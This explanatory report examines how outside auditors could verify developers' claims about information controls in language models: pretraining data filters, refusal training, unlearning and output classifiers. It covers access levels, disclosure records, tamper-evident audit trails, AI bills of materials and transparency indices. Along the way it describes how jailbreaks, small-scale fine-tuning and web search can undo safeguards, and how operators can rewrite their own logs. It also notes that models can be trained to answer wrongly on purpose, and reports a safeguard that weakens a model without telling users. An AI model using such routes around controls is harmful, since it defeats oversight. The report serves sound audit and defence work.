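# Checking the safety controls claimed for large language models: disclosure, the cost of verification and the limits of outside audits

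## Information controls and what it means to verify one

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a very large collection of writing. This writing tends to include things the developer does not want the model to pass on, such as private details about people or methods for making weapons. An information control is any measure meant to stop a model from holding or giving out a certain kind of information.

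Most outsiders know of these controls only because a developer says they exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim of this sort is true. This is hard because a model without the information often behaves like one that has it and withholds it, so an auditor has to know how developers build a model and where in that process each control sits.

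### From raw text to finished product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of research on general-purpose AI, divides the development stack into six stages: data collection and curation, pretraining, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring and updates after release.

Developers gather text largely from the internet and then clean it. Data filtering, the removal of chosen material before the model is trained on it, happens at this stage. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so software selects what to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-step filter to keep models ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two suspect terms. A classifier (a small program trained to sort text into categories) then checked whether each flagged document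 dealt with the unwanted subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and skipped the classifier, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version left out the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

Filters can also remove single tokens, the words or word fragments in which a model reads text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They found that removing tokens weakened the unwanted ability as much as removing whole documents, with less harm to the model's other abilities. Developers of biological models already filter out data on some viruses. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein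 Language Models* (2026), the training data of Evo 2 excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from the whole collection. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Any material the filter missed can end up in the model's weights. The cleanest way to measure the filter's effect would be to repeat pretraining without it, but this is rarely affordable.

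In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (which rewards some answers and penalises others). This stage includes refusal training and unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. Post-training can involve more than one model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer trained a separate safety model from the pretrained weights, then used it and a more general model as joint teachers for the final version. An auditor checking Beam's safety training would therefore have to examine two training runs and the step that combined their results.

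People use language models through systems built around them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, content processing and web access. The developer can add controls to the system without changing the model's weights. One such control is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's request. Another is an output classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes some of them. Developers also attach tools such as web search, which can undermine a control by fetching text that a filter removed. Developers continue to fine-tune the model and connect it to new sources after release, so a control that works at first may later fail.

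### An invented example

Suppose that a developer publishes the following statement about a new model. The developer, the model and the statement are all invented.

> We removed hazardous virology text from the pretraining data. We trained the model to refuse requests for such material. We screen its answers before users see them.

The public uses this model through a chat app with web search, and businesses use it through an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests.

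Real statements can be about as brief. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists duplicates, personal data and sexual content among the things its developer filtered, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future models. The invented statement at least names a subject, though someone had to decide what counted as "hazardous". When O'Brien and colleagues checked whether their filter had damaged their model's knowledge of ordinary biology, they left out virology questions because virology overlapped too much with the material they were trying to remove. A vaccine researcher would want many of the papers that the invented developer wants to remove.

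### Four states that look alike

Suppose a user asks the invented model how to make a virus spread more easily and gets nothing useful. The model may never have learned the material. It may have learned the material and then had it suppressed, so that the weights still contain it in some form but the answers do not show it. It may be able to answer but refuse. Or it may answer in full, and a classifier blocks the text before the user sees it.

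An explicit refusal or a wrong answer reveals little about whether a model has the information. A developer can train a model to decline questions it could not have answered anyway, and can train or instruct it to give wrong answers on purpose. The four states are worth distinguishing because they differ in how much work it takes to extract the information.

A blocking classifier protects only the system it is part of. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, by theft or because the developer published them, gets the model without the classifier. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such safeguards can also hide the underlying model's capabilities from evaluators.

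Refusal is trained into a model's weights, but it is fairly easy to bypass or remove. Users bypass it with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to evade the training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one crowdsourcing effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Someone who can fine-tune the model can overcome refusal even more easily. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

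Suppression is harder to define, and researchers disagree about where it ends and removal begins. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts material as erased if no prompt, password or other trigger can bring the ability back without changing the weights. Two common unlearning methods meet that standard, even though light fine-tuning can restore some of what such methods removed. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", sets a stricter standard, under which unlearning should approximate a model trained without the material from the start. A method that only makes certain answers less likely serves a different purpose.

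The stricter standard seems right for a safety claim, because an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model. The structure of a model also gives reason to doubt the looser standard. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) separates the part of a model that turns internal activity into words from the larger part that produces the activity. Changing only the first part can stop the model from giving an answer while the information stays recoverable from the second.

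Suppression does leave traces, however. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares real unlearning methods against reference models built so that certain facts were present, absent or suppressed. The unlearned models relearned the facts much faster than a model that had never been trained on them. They also gave the correct answer a much lower probability than a model with no knowledge of the question would give it by guessing.

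A model that never learned the material is the most resistant to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology over 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), and the models remained substantially resistant. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still use what it reads about it, though. When the same team put a passage containing the answer in front of each question, the filtered models did well. The team then added circuit breaking, a suppression method that scrambles the model's internal processing of chosen subjects. This prevented the models from using the passages, but only until the team fine-tuned them too. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy case to show why a more thorough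 filter would not solve the problem. If a developer removes everything about tigers from a model that still knows about cats, stripes and size, a user can explain what a tiger is in one sentence. In the invented chat app, web search could supply that sentence without the user having to know it.

One product can be in several of these states at once, for different questions or even for the same one. The invented developer claims three layers of control, but the user sees only the effect of the last one to act. If the classifier blocks an answer because it contains hazardous virology, then the model produced hazardous virology, so refusal training failed on that request and filtering probably did too. The product looks safe to the user, but an auditor who can see the blocked answer has evidence that the two earlier controls failed.

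### Three questions about one claim

A client may want an auditor to determine whether the developer applied the control as described, whether the control has the claimed effect, or whether it is active in the product people use. The answers to these questions differ more often than one might expect.

O'Brien and colleagues applied one measure as planned, but it did not work. They had another language model rewrite biology papers so that the content was false, and mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining, expecting this to strengthen the filter. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and their filtered models often scored higher on the biothreat questions after this training. An inspector who checked only whether the false papers went into the training run would still have passed the measure.

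A control can also work in testing and be missing from the product. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal in the weeks before release, so that the version evaluators tested differs from the one the developer ships. Brundage and colleagues use the disabling of one safety feature, a small change with large consequences, to illustrate how hard it is for an auditor to be sure of having seen everything. They call the underlying mistake, drawing a conclusion about the whole from one component, abstraction error.

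For the invented statement, the questions work out as follows.

| Claim | Did the developer apply it as described? | Does it have the claimed effect? | Is it active in the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed hazardous virology text | Did the filter run on every data source, under the stated rules? | Does the model lack knowledge that it would have had without the filter? | Do the app and the API run this model, and does web search bring the text back? |
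| Trained the model to refuse | Did post-training include virology requests, and how many? | Does the model still refuse after rewording, translation or a jailbreak? | Has a later update or a new system prompt weakened the refusals? |
| Screens answers | Does the classifier exist, and what does it look for? | How many hazardous answers does it miss, and how many harmless ones does it stop? | Is it switched on for API customers as well as in the app? |

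The developer's statement describes three things the developer did but doesn't mention their effect. Most readers will take it to mean that the model cannot help anyone with a dangerous virus. Before any testing starts, an auditor needs to agree with the client which of those two claims to examine.

### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can find out depends on what the developer lets them see. So does the audit's assurance level, which is a grade for how much confidence its conclusions deserve. The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing, with an addition by Casper and colleagues.

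With black-box access, the auditor can only send requests and read answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect or modify the model's weights and internal activity, and so also fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access, the category that Casper and colleagues added, extends beyond the model to the data, code, records and staff.

In the virology case, an auditor with black-box access to the live app can discover that hazardous answers get through. If none do, the auditor cannot tell which layer is responsible, because black-box access doesn't let them test an input or output filter separately from the model. With white-box access, the auditor can fine-tune the model on virology and see how quickly the ability appears, which helps to distinguish a model that suppresses the knowledge from one that lacks it. White-box access doesn't show which documents the developer removed. To check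 that, the auditor needs the filter's code, the discarded text and the logs, but these don't prove that the finished model lacks the knowledge.

Researchers define black-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access when a developer gives evaluators a version without refusal training or turns off the classifiers for them, although an evaluator can learn much more from either arrangement than from the public app. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues classify it as "outside-the-box" access.

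The definition of grey-box access, the category between black-box and white-box, varies most. Casper and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each word. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to the logs and system prompts of a deployed product, with no view of the internals. Two audits could therefore both report grey-box access but share no evidence except the model's answers.

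## What a developer would have to disclose, claim by claim

A developer that deleted a single paper could truthfully say, "We removed hazardous virology text from the pretraining data." Almost any set of facts would satisfy that claim, so nobody can check it. Before asking for evidence, an auditor has to get the developer to state which model and data it means, what it counts as hazardous, and how many errors it will admit to.

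Rewritten this way, the sentence might become:

> Before pretraining version 4.1, we ran filter 7 on every source in our data register. It caught 95% of a test set of 2,000 documents that virologists had judged hazardous under our written definition. We also ran it on all fine-tuning data and all training text generated by other models.

A developer would have to make each part of its safety statement specific enough to be proved false, and disclose the records that would help to show whether it is. For example, "We trained the model to refuse" would become a claim that version 4.1 declines a stated share of the requests in a named test set, including translated and reworded ones. "We screen its answers" would become a claim that a particular classifier reads every answer in the app and the API, apart from listed exemptions, and misses no more than a stated share of the hazardous ones.

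Laws on data transparency can be loose in the same way. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term "specification gap" for the difference between what a rule aims to achieve and the disclosures it requires. For example, people who want to know whether a model was trained on their personal data need a way to look themselves up in the dataset, but the team found no current policy that gives them one.

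Shen and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which a data disclosure can be wrong. The developer may list data it never used, or leave out data it did use. Omissions are much harder to catch because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. But an auditor has to rule them out to verify a filtering claim, since the claim covers the whole collection and one unlisted source can make it false.

### Records about the data

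The auditor needs a register of every source, including purchased datasets, with a log showing whether the filter ran on each. The auditor also needs the definition of the banned material, with borderline examples, about which reasonable people will disagree. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, point out that a developer may want to filter out racist text although a model may need to see some to recognise racism. They would require developers to report their choices rather than impose one definition on everybody.

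The filter's code is of little use without its thresholds. A classifier typically gives each document a score, and the developer discards documents that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lets more text through with no change to the classifier.

Developers would also have to disclose a filter's error rates, which they could easily replace with a less informative number, the share of documents removed. Suppose a collection of 500 million documents includes 50,000 that contain hazardous virology, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly removes 1% of the harmless documents. It leaves 2,500 hazardous documents and discards about 5 million documents in total, or 1.01% of the collection. A much worse filter, which catches only half of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes as many harmless ones, discards 1.00%, so someone who sees only the share removed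 can't tell the two filters apart.

An auditor also learns little from reading a random sample of the documents that remain after filtering. With the better filter, about one remaining document in 200,000 is hazardous, so a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none. With the worse filter, the sample will still probably contain none. The auditor therefore needs a test set of documents known to be hazardous, preferably chosen by people who didn't build the filter, and the filter's miss rate on that set. The developer should report the rate for each language, since an English keyword list may miss a paper in Russian.

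Charnock and colleagues sort disclosures to outside evaluators into minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels. For training data, the minimal level includes the topics and websites the developer excluded. The substantial level adds an estimate of how much dual-use information (material with both harmless and harmful uses) got past the filters. Only the comprehensive level includes the filtering criteria and a controlled way to query the datasets, so an auditor would need that level to check the virology filter.

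The invented statement also covers only pretraining. Hazardous text could return through fine-tuning examples or synthetic data, which is text a model writes for use in training. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a model could write dangerous synthetic text before it has been given safety training and output filters. Suppose the invented developer's previous model, which had no virology filter, wrote ten million biology exercises for the new one. Even if the pretraining filter worked perfectly, the new model might still learn virology from the exercises. The auditor would need to know which model wrote them, from what prompts, and whether anyone filtered the results. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a developer can generate such data covertly, without an outside supplier, so an auditor has to rely on the developer's word more than for text bought from a vendor.

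### Records about training

An auditor checking the claim about refusals needs the history of the training run, even if the records of the data are perfect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the training settings and the starting weights.

The order of the stages matters because later fine-tuning, for example to make the model more helpful with biology homework, could weaken refusals it learned earlier. The auditor can investigate this with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If a checkpoint from just before refusal training answers virology questions well, the model had the knowledge and the filter had failed. The auditor also needs the settings, such as how strongly each example could change the weights, and the random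 seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the computer's random choices, including the order in which the model sees the documents. Without it, anyone repeating part of the run would be doing a somewhat different experiment.

In reinforcement learning, the developer also has to define what earns a reward. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which once weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, about two years after introducing the weighting, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Someone who saw the formula early might have questioned it. If the invented developer's reward formula gives one point for refusing a virology request and two for a detailed answer,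 it is better evidence than the press release of what the model was trained to do.

All of these records could describe some other model. To connect them to the released one, the developer can use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The developer puts the hash of the final weights in the training record, and the auditor checks that it matches the hash of the weights on the developer's servers. This check detects a swapped file, but a developer could still put the correct hash in a false training record. Detecting that requires separate methods, some of them cryptographic.

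### Records about the product

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. Months after launch, a customer complains that the chatbot recommended an unsuitable loan. The bank has to find out which version of the model the customer used, with what instructions and settings, and who had approved them. In many companies, that information is scattered across configuration files, test software and email threads.

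An auditor of the invented chat app faces the same problem and a few others. The developer may have rules that reroute suspicious requests to a different model, in which case the auditor's virology questions test that model and not the one in the announcement. The developer would also have to provide separate records of web search, including any filter on the pages it fetches, and of the system prompt, which may be the only thing keeping the model from answering those questions.

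A developer might switch off the classifier for vetted vaccine laboratories, a large business customer or its own staff, and such exemptions are easy to forget. Staff use is a growing concern because developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose that developers disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, either publicly or in private reports to regulators.

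The more a record would help an attacker or a competitor, the fewer people should see it. The invented developer's claims, and the records it would have to disclose for each, are as follows.

| Claim | Record | Who may see it | What stays uncheckable without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hazardous virology" has a fixed meaning | Written definition, borderline examples, date of each revision | Public for the definition, auditor for the examples | Whether the developer narrowed the definition to suit the results |
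| The filter ran on all pretraining data | Register of sources, with a filter log for each | Auditor and regulator | Whether an unfiltered source went into training |
| The filter follows the stated rules | Code, keyword list, classifier, thresholds, discarded text | Auditor, on the developer's premises | What the rules let through, and what they removed by mistake |
| The filter misses little | Test set, error rates by language, share removed | Public for the rates, auditor for the test set | How much hazardous text remained |
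| Later stages did not bring the material back | Fine-tuning data, synthetic data with its prompts, list of models that wrote it | Auditor | Whether the model learned virology after pretraining |
| Training taught the model to refuse | Order of stages, checkpoints, seeds, settings, refusal examples, reward definitions | Auditor | Whether refusals hide knowledge, and whether later training weakened them |
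| The records belong to the released model | Hashes of the datasets, checkpoints and final weights | Public | Whether the auditor has the history of a different model |
| The app and the API run this model | Exact version in each product by date, rerouting rules | Public for the version, auditor for the rules | Which model answered a given request |
| A classifier screens every answer | Classifier version, thresholds, error rates, exemptions including staff use | Auditor and regulator | Who receives unscreened answers |
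| Web search does not supply the missing text | List of connected tools, filters on fetched pages | Public for the list, auditor for the filters | Whether the product restores what the filter removed |
| The controls are still on | System prompts, change log with the name of each approver | Auditor and regulator | When a control lapsed, and who allowed it |

### How an audit trail exposes tampering

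An auditor who receives these records cannot tell whether someone altered them beforehand. Ojewale and colleagues propose that developers keep an audit trail, a chronological record that links technical events to the decisions behind them and makes later alterations detectable.

Small programs attached to the developer's existing tools write an entry whenever something relevant happens, such as the start of a training run or a change to the product's settings. Each entry carries the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and product concerned. Staff add entries of their own when they approve a release, waive a control or vouch for something such as a licence. The trail of the invented developer might include these three:

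1. Entry 41: an engineer registers the filtered dataset and its hash.
2. Entry 42: a manager waives the filter for a purchased set of journal articles, citing a deadline.
3. Entry 43: pretraining begins on both.

Entry 42 makes the public statement misleading, so somebody might later want to delete it. To make a deletion detectable, the software computes a hash for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If H is the hash function, then h₄₂ = H(entry 42, h₄₁) and h₄₃ = H(entry 43, h₄₂). If entry 42 is deleted, h₄₃ no longer matches, and an auditor who recomputes the chain from the beginning will find the break. The team built a small open-source version that attaches to a common training program with a few lines of code.

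Whoever controls the storage can still alter an entry in the chain and then recompute every later hash, as *AuditWeave* (2026), a similar system, acknowledges. Regularly sending the latest hash to an independent timestamping service would expose this, because the rewritten chain would no longer match the outside copy. Ojewale and colleagues treat such anchoring as optional and write that replaying the chain shows that nobody has truncated it. That seems too generous, because a chain missing its last ten entries still replays correctly, and only an outside copy of the final hash would reveal the loss. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that a log kept by the operator still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

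Anchoring can't reveal events that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If the invented developer's engineers copied the journal articles into the training data by hand, on a machine without the logging software, the chain would be intact and the auditor would see nothing wrong. The best remedy is probably comparing the trail with records that the developer doesn't control. Hausenloy and colleagues want data vendors to report their datasets too, which would let a regulator compare what the vendors sold with what the developer says it used.

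### What a bill of materials adds

A software bill of materials is a structured list of a program's components, and an AI bill of materials also lists datasets, models and training settings. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) explains that model cards, the documents that often accompany models, mainly describe behaviour and intended use, whereas a bill of materials describes the supply chain in a machine-readable form. A regulator could therefore check a thousand bills of materials automatically for a missing dataset hash.

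*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends linking the bill of materials to a dataset by its hash instead of exposing the contents. If the invented developer later shows the dataset to an auditor in a locked room, the auditor can confirm that it matches the bill and rerun the filter on it.

A bill of materials that the developer fills in by hand only restates the developer's original statement in a tidier form. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that fills in the bill automatically, and they intend a neutral party to run it.

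1. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings, but cannot run any other code on the platform.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and records the software and hardware it uses.
3. It computes hashes of the inputs and outputs, including the dataset and the finished model.
4. It puts the hashes in a signed record of the training step, then writes the bill of materials and signs that too. The signature depends on a secret key that only the platform holds.
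5. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and anyone with a copy of the dataset or the model can check it against its hash.

In the team's tests, producing the bill took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. These were tiny jobs on a single computer, so the results are a poor guide to how long it would take to hash the data for a large language model. The restriction on running code is a bigger obstacle. The platform accepts only pre-approved TensorFlow jobs that sort items into categories or predict numbers, from tables or images. Developers of leading models write their own training code and run it on their own machines or rented ones, and they would lose much of that freedom on such a platform. The team suggests that secure hardware might eventually restore some of it.

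The platform doesn't assess the content of the data either. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass. A dataset full of hazardous virology would also pass, and its hash would match. Because the bill covers only the training step, it can't show that anyone filtered the data beforehand.

### Who gets to see the records

One reason developers withhold this information is trade secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they usually share little about their training data. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused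 to block the law while the case continues, and criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). Popular AI reported that xAI argued its appeal on November 18 and that the court had not ruled by November 28 (*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a summary reveals much, because a company can say that it filters its data without disclosing the method it invented for doing so. This is persuasive for the California law, but it also means that a summary would not be enough for an auditor checking the virology filter, who needs the method itself. Cen and Alur regard the training procedure as arguably the most valuable intellectual property connected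 with a commercial model, so the trade-secret objection is much stronger against publishing the full set of records than against publishing a summary.

Most of these records don't need to be public, though. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that developers above a certain size disclose their pretraining and post-training datasets to a government auditor or other third-party evaluator through a secure platform. Developers would also report the data's sources, composition and filtering, and any significant changes in how they handle it. Hausenloy and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal of this kind. Hattingh is sceptical of xAI's case but allows that disclosure to regulators might satisfy some of the public's interest. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, including document rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire, and logs of which files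 a visitor opened. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely. Some laws would still need to change, since Cen and Alur point out that the risk assessment section of California's privacy law doesn't require businesses to divulge trade secrets.

The same arrangement addresses most of the concern about attackers. An attacker could use a keyword list to choose which subjects to restore by fine-tuning, and a classifier's threshold to help write requests that fall below it. The discarded text is more dangerous still, because an effective filter gathers hazardous virology in one place. If the developer keeps that text at all, an auditor should inspect it on site. Publishing the general definition and the error rates is much less risky, because an attacker who learns that a model has little knowledge of virology still has to find the information.

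Confidentiality is less help against lawsuits. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 essay from a company that hosts models and datasets, lists fear of legal exposure among developers' reasons for secrecy. It notes that Meta disclosed little about the data for its Llama 2 model after a copyright lawsuit cited a collection of books used to train its predecessor. Shen and colleagues think a developer may rationally break a disclosure law. In California the likely penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, while an honest disclosure could invite a far more expensive copyright or privacy case. Giving the records to an auditor doesn't remove this risk, because a court may still order the developer to open its data to the people suing it. Shen and colleagues mention a recent US ruling that let data owners inspect a developer's training data.

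One answer is a safe harbour, which Brundage and colleagues describe as reduced penalties or immunity for a company that finds a violation through auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it. They would exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases. But if the safe harbour covered only penalties from regulators, authors could still sue, so a developer with a legally doubtful collection of books would still have reason to keep its register of sources vague. The auditor of the virology filter would then lose access to a record because of a legal risk unrelated to virology.

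Whoever receives the records must also be able to check them. Shen and colleagues compare data disclosure with food labels in the United States, where random samples in 1994 showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two responsible agencies have since stopped checking labels by random sampling. Those agencies employ plenty of food scientists, but government bodies have few AI experts. A regulator that receives an entire training dataset but has nobody to rerun the filter on a sample will know little about the virology claim beyond what the developer chose to say.

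## What developers publish now and what the law requires

Developers publish few of the records an auditor needs. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have tracked this since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their main model. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as a language model, that people adapt to many uses.)

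### How the index scores developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern how people get and use it. A company earns a point when its public information meets the written standard for an indicator. To earn the point for licensed data sources, for example, it has to name the five largest.

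The team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven agreed. It compiled reports on six more from public documents, partly with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, and these changes raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into responding to the team.

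The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest in the history of the index. Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses, came next with 72 and 66. xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, with an average of 36.

Companies scored lowest on some of the subjects that matter most to someone checking a filter. On average they earned 15% of the points for the properties of their data (such as its size and languages), 31% for how they acquired it, and 26% for computing power. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, earned none of the five points for data properties. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power their final training run used.

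The companies were more open about safeguards, though mostly about which ones they had. Eight listed the safeguards they added in post-training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well these worked. None published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may see their computing power as a competitive advantage. But IBM can be sued in the same courts, and it earned every point in this part of the index. It put the total cost of the model at about $10 million, so it was probably revealing less of competitive value than a leading developer would. It also advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy, which gives it a commercial reason to disclose more.

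An auditor couldn't check the hypothetical developer's virology filter even if the developer earned a perfect score. Three indicators cover how a company processes its data, why, and by what techniques, but none covers how much unwanted material the filter misses. A company can also earn some points without providing the information, by explaining that a supplier holds it or that a contract forbids disclosure.

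### Whether disclosure is getting worse

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell by about 17 points in 2025. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford HAI, one of the institutes behind the index, reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

Some of this fall is due to a harder test. The team wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, adapted 36 old ones and left only nine unchanged. Companies could once earn a point for any clear description of several things their model could do, but now they have to list the abilities they specifically trained it for. The team also added four companies in 2025, and all four scored below the average.

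The information that companies stopped publishing is better evidence of a decline in transparency. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and this drop doesn't depend on how any indicator is worded.

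The website lists the December 2025 edition as the latest, and no 2026 edition appears to exist. The 2025 scores cover models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. An auditor checking a newer model has to read what its developer publishes.

### What current documents contain about training data

Developers usually disclose safety controls in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its training, tests and safeguards. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training, which begins on page 6, is less than two pages long, while the section on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning is more than 25.

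Anthropic (2026) summarises its system cards on a website called the Transparency Hub. The passage about Claude Opus 5.5's training data is two sentences long. The first lists the kinds of source used: public online information, public and private datasets, user data, and synthetic data. The second mentions several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". The passages for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 are nearly the same, but give slightly more detail about which user data Anthropic may include.

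"Classification" could mean a filter for hazardous virology or a program that sorts web pages by language. An auditor with full access could confirm the claim by finding that Anthropic had run any classifier.

On the same website, Anthropic is much more specific about refusals. It reports that Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful requests in a test of 61 such requests, each repeated ten times. An auditor with the requests could rerun the test and get a different result.

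OpenAI has also published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page form that EU law requires. It gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the largest of three bands on the form. Since that band has no upper limit, OpenAI could add an unfiltered source of a trillion tokens without ticking a different box. The only dataset the form names is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI listed kinds of website, such as "legal and government resources", but no domain names.

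The entry on synthetic data is probably the most useful one for someone checking a virology filter. OpenAI says the data was generated by models including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, as well as specialised models it doesn't name. An auditor could start with the three named models.

The table compares the two developers' passages on eight items that an auditor of a data filter would want.

| Item | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra |
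|---|---|---|
| Names of the main sources | No | In part: Common Crawl and OpenAI's own crawler |
| Amount of text | No | In part: a band with no upper limit |
| Definition of the hazardous subjects removed | No | No |
| Filtering method | In part: "classification" | In part: keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers, as possible measures against illegal content |
| Thresholds | No | No |
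| Error rates | No | No |
| Share of the data removed | No | No |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | No | In part: three named, others unnamed |

Anthropic partly supplies one of the eight and OpenAI partly supplies four, but neither supplies any in full. OpenAI also states that its disclosures cover all later releases of the model, so the form won't help an auditor tell one version from the next.

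Outsiders can check a few of OpenAI's other statements. OpenAI says its crawler is designed to obey robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website crawlers should skip. The website's owner can check this by comparing the file with the server's log of visits. Outsiders have no similar way to check OpenAI's statement that it filtered the text "for quality and safety".

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest results because they depend on Anthropic's internal testing tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. The analysis found the same practices in cards from OpenAI and Google.

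Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more than those two companies about contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. But it also found that Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contamination, and had added a safeguard that weakens the model on some advanced tasks without telling users. Contamination figures would interest even an auditor who didn't care about benchmark scores, because to produce them a developer has to search its training data for particular passages, which is much the same job as looking for virology papers that a filter missed.

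Smaller developers sometimes publish far more. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Italian company's model, gives the number of training tokens, the training stages, the type and number of chips, the hours they ran and the approximate cost (€500,000).

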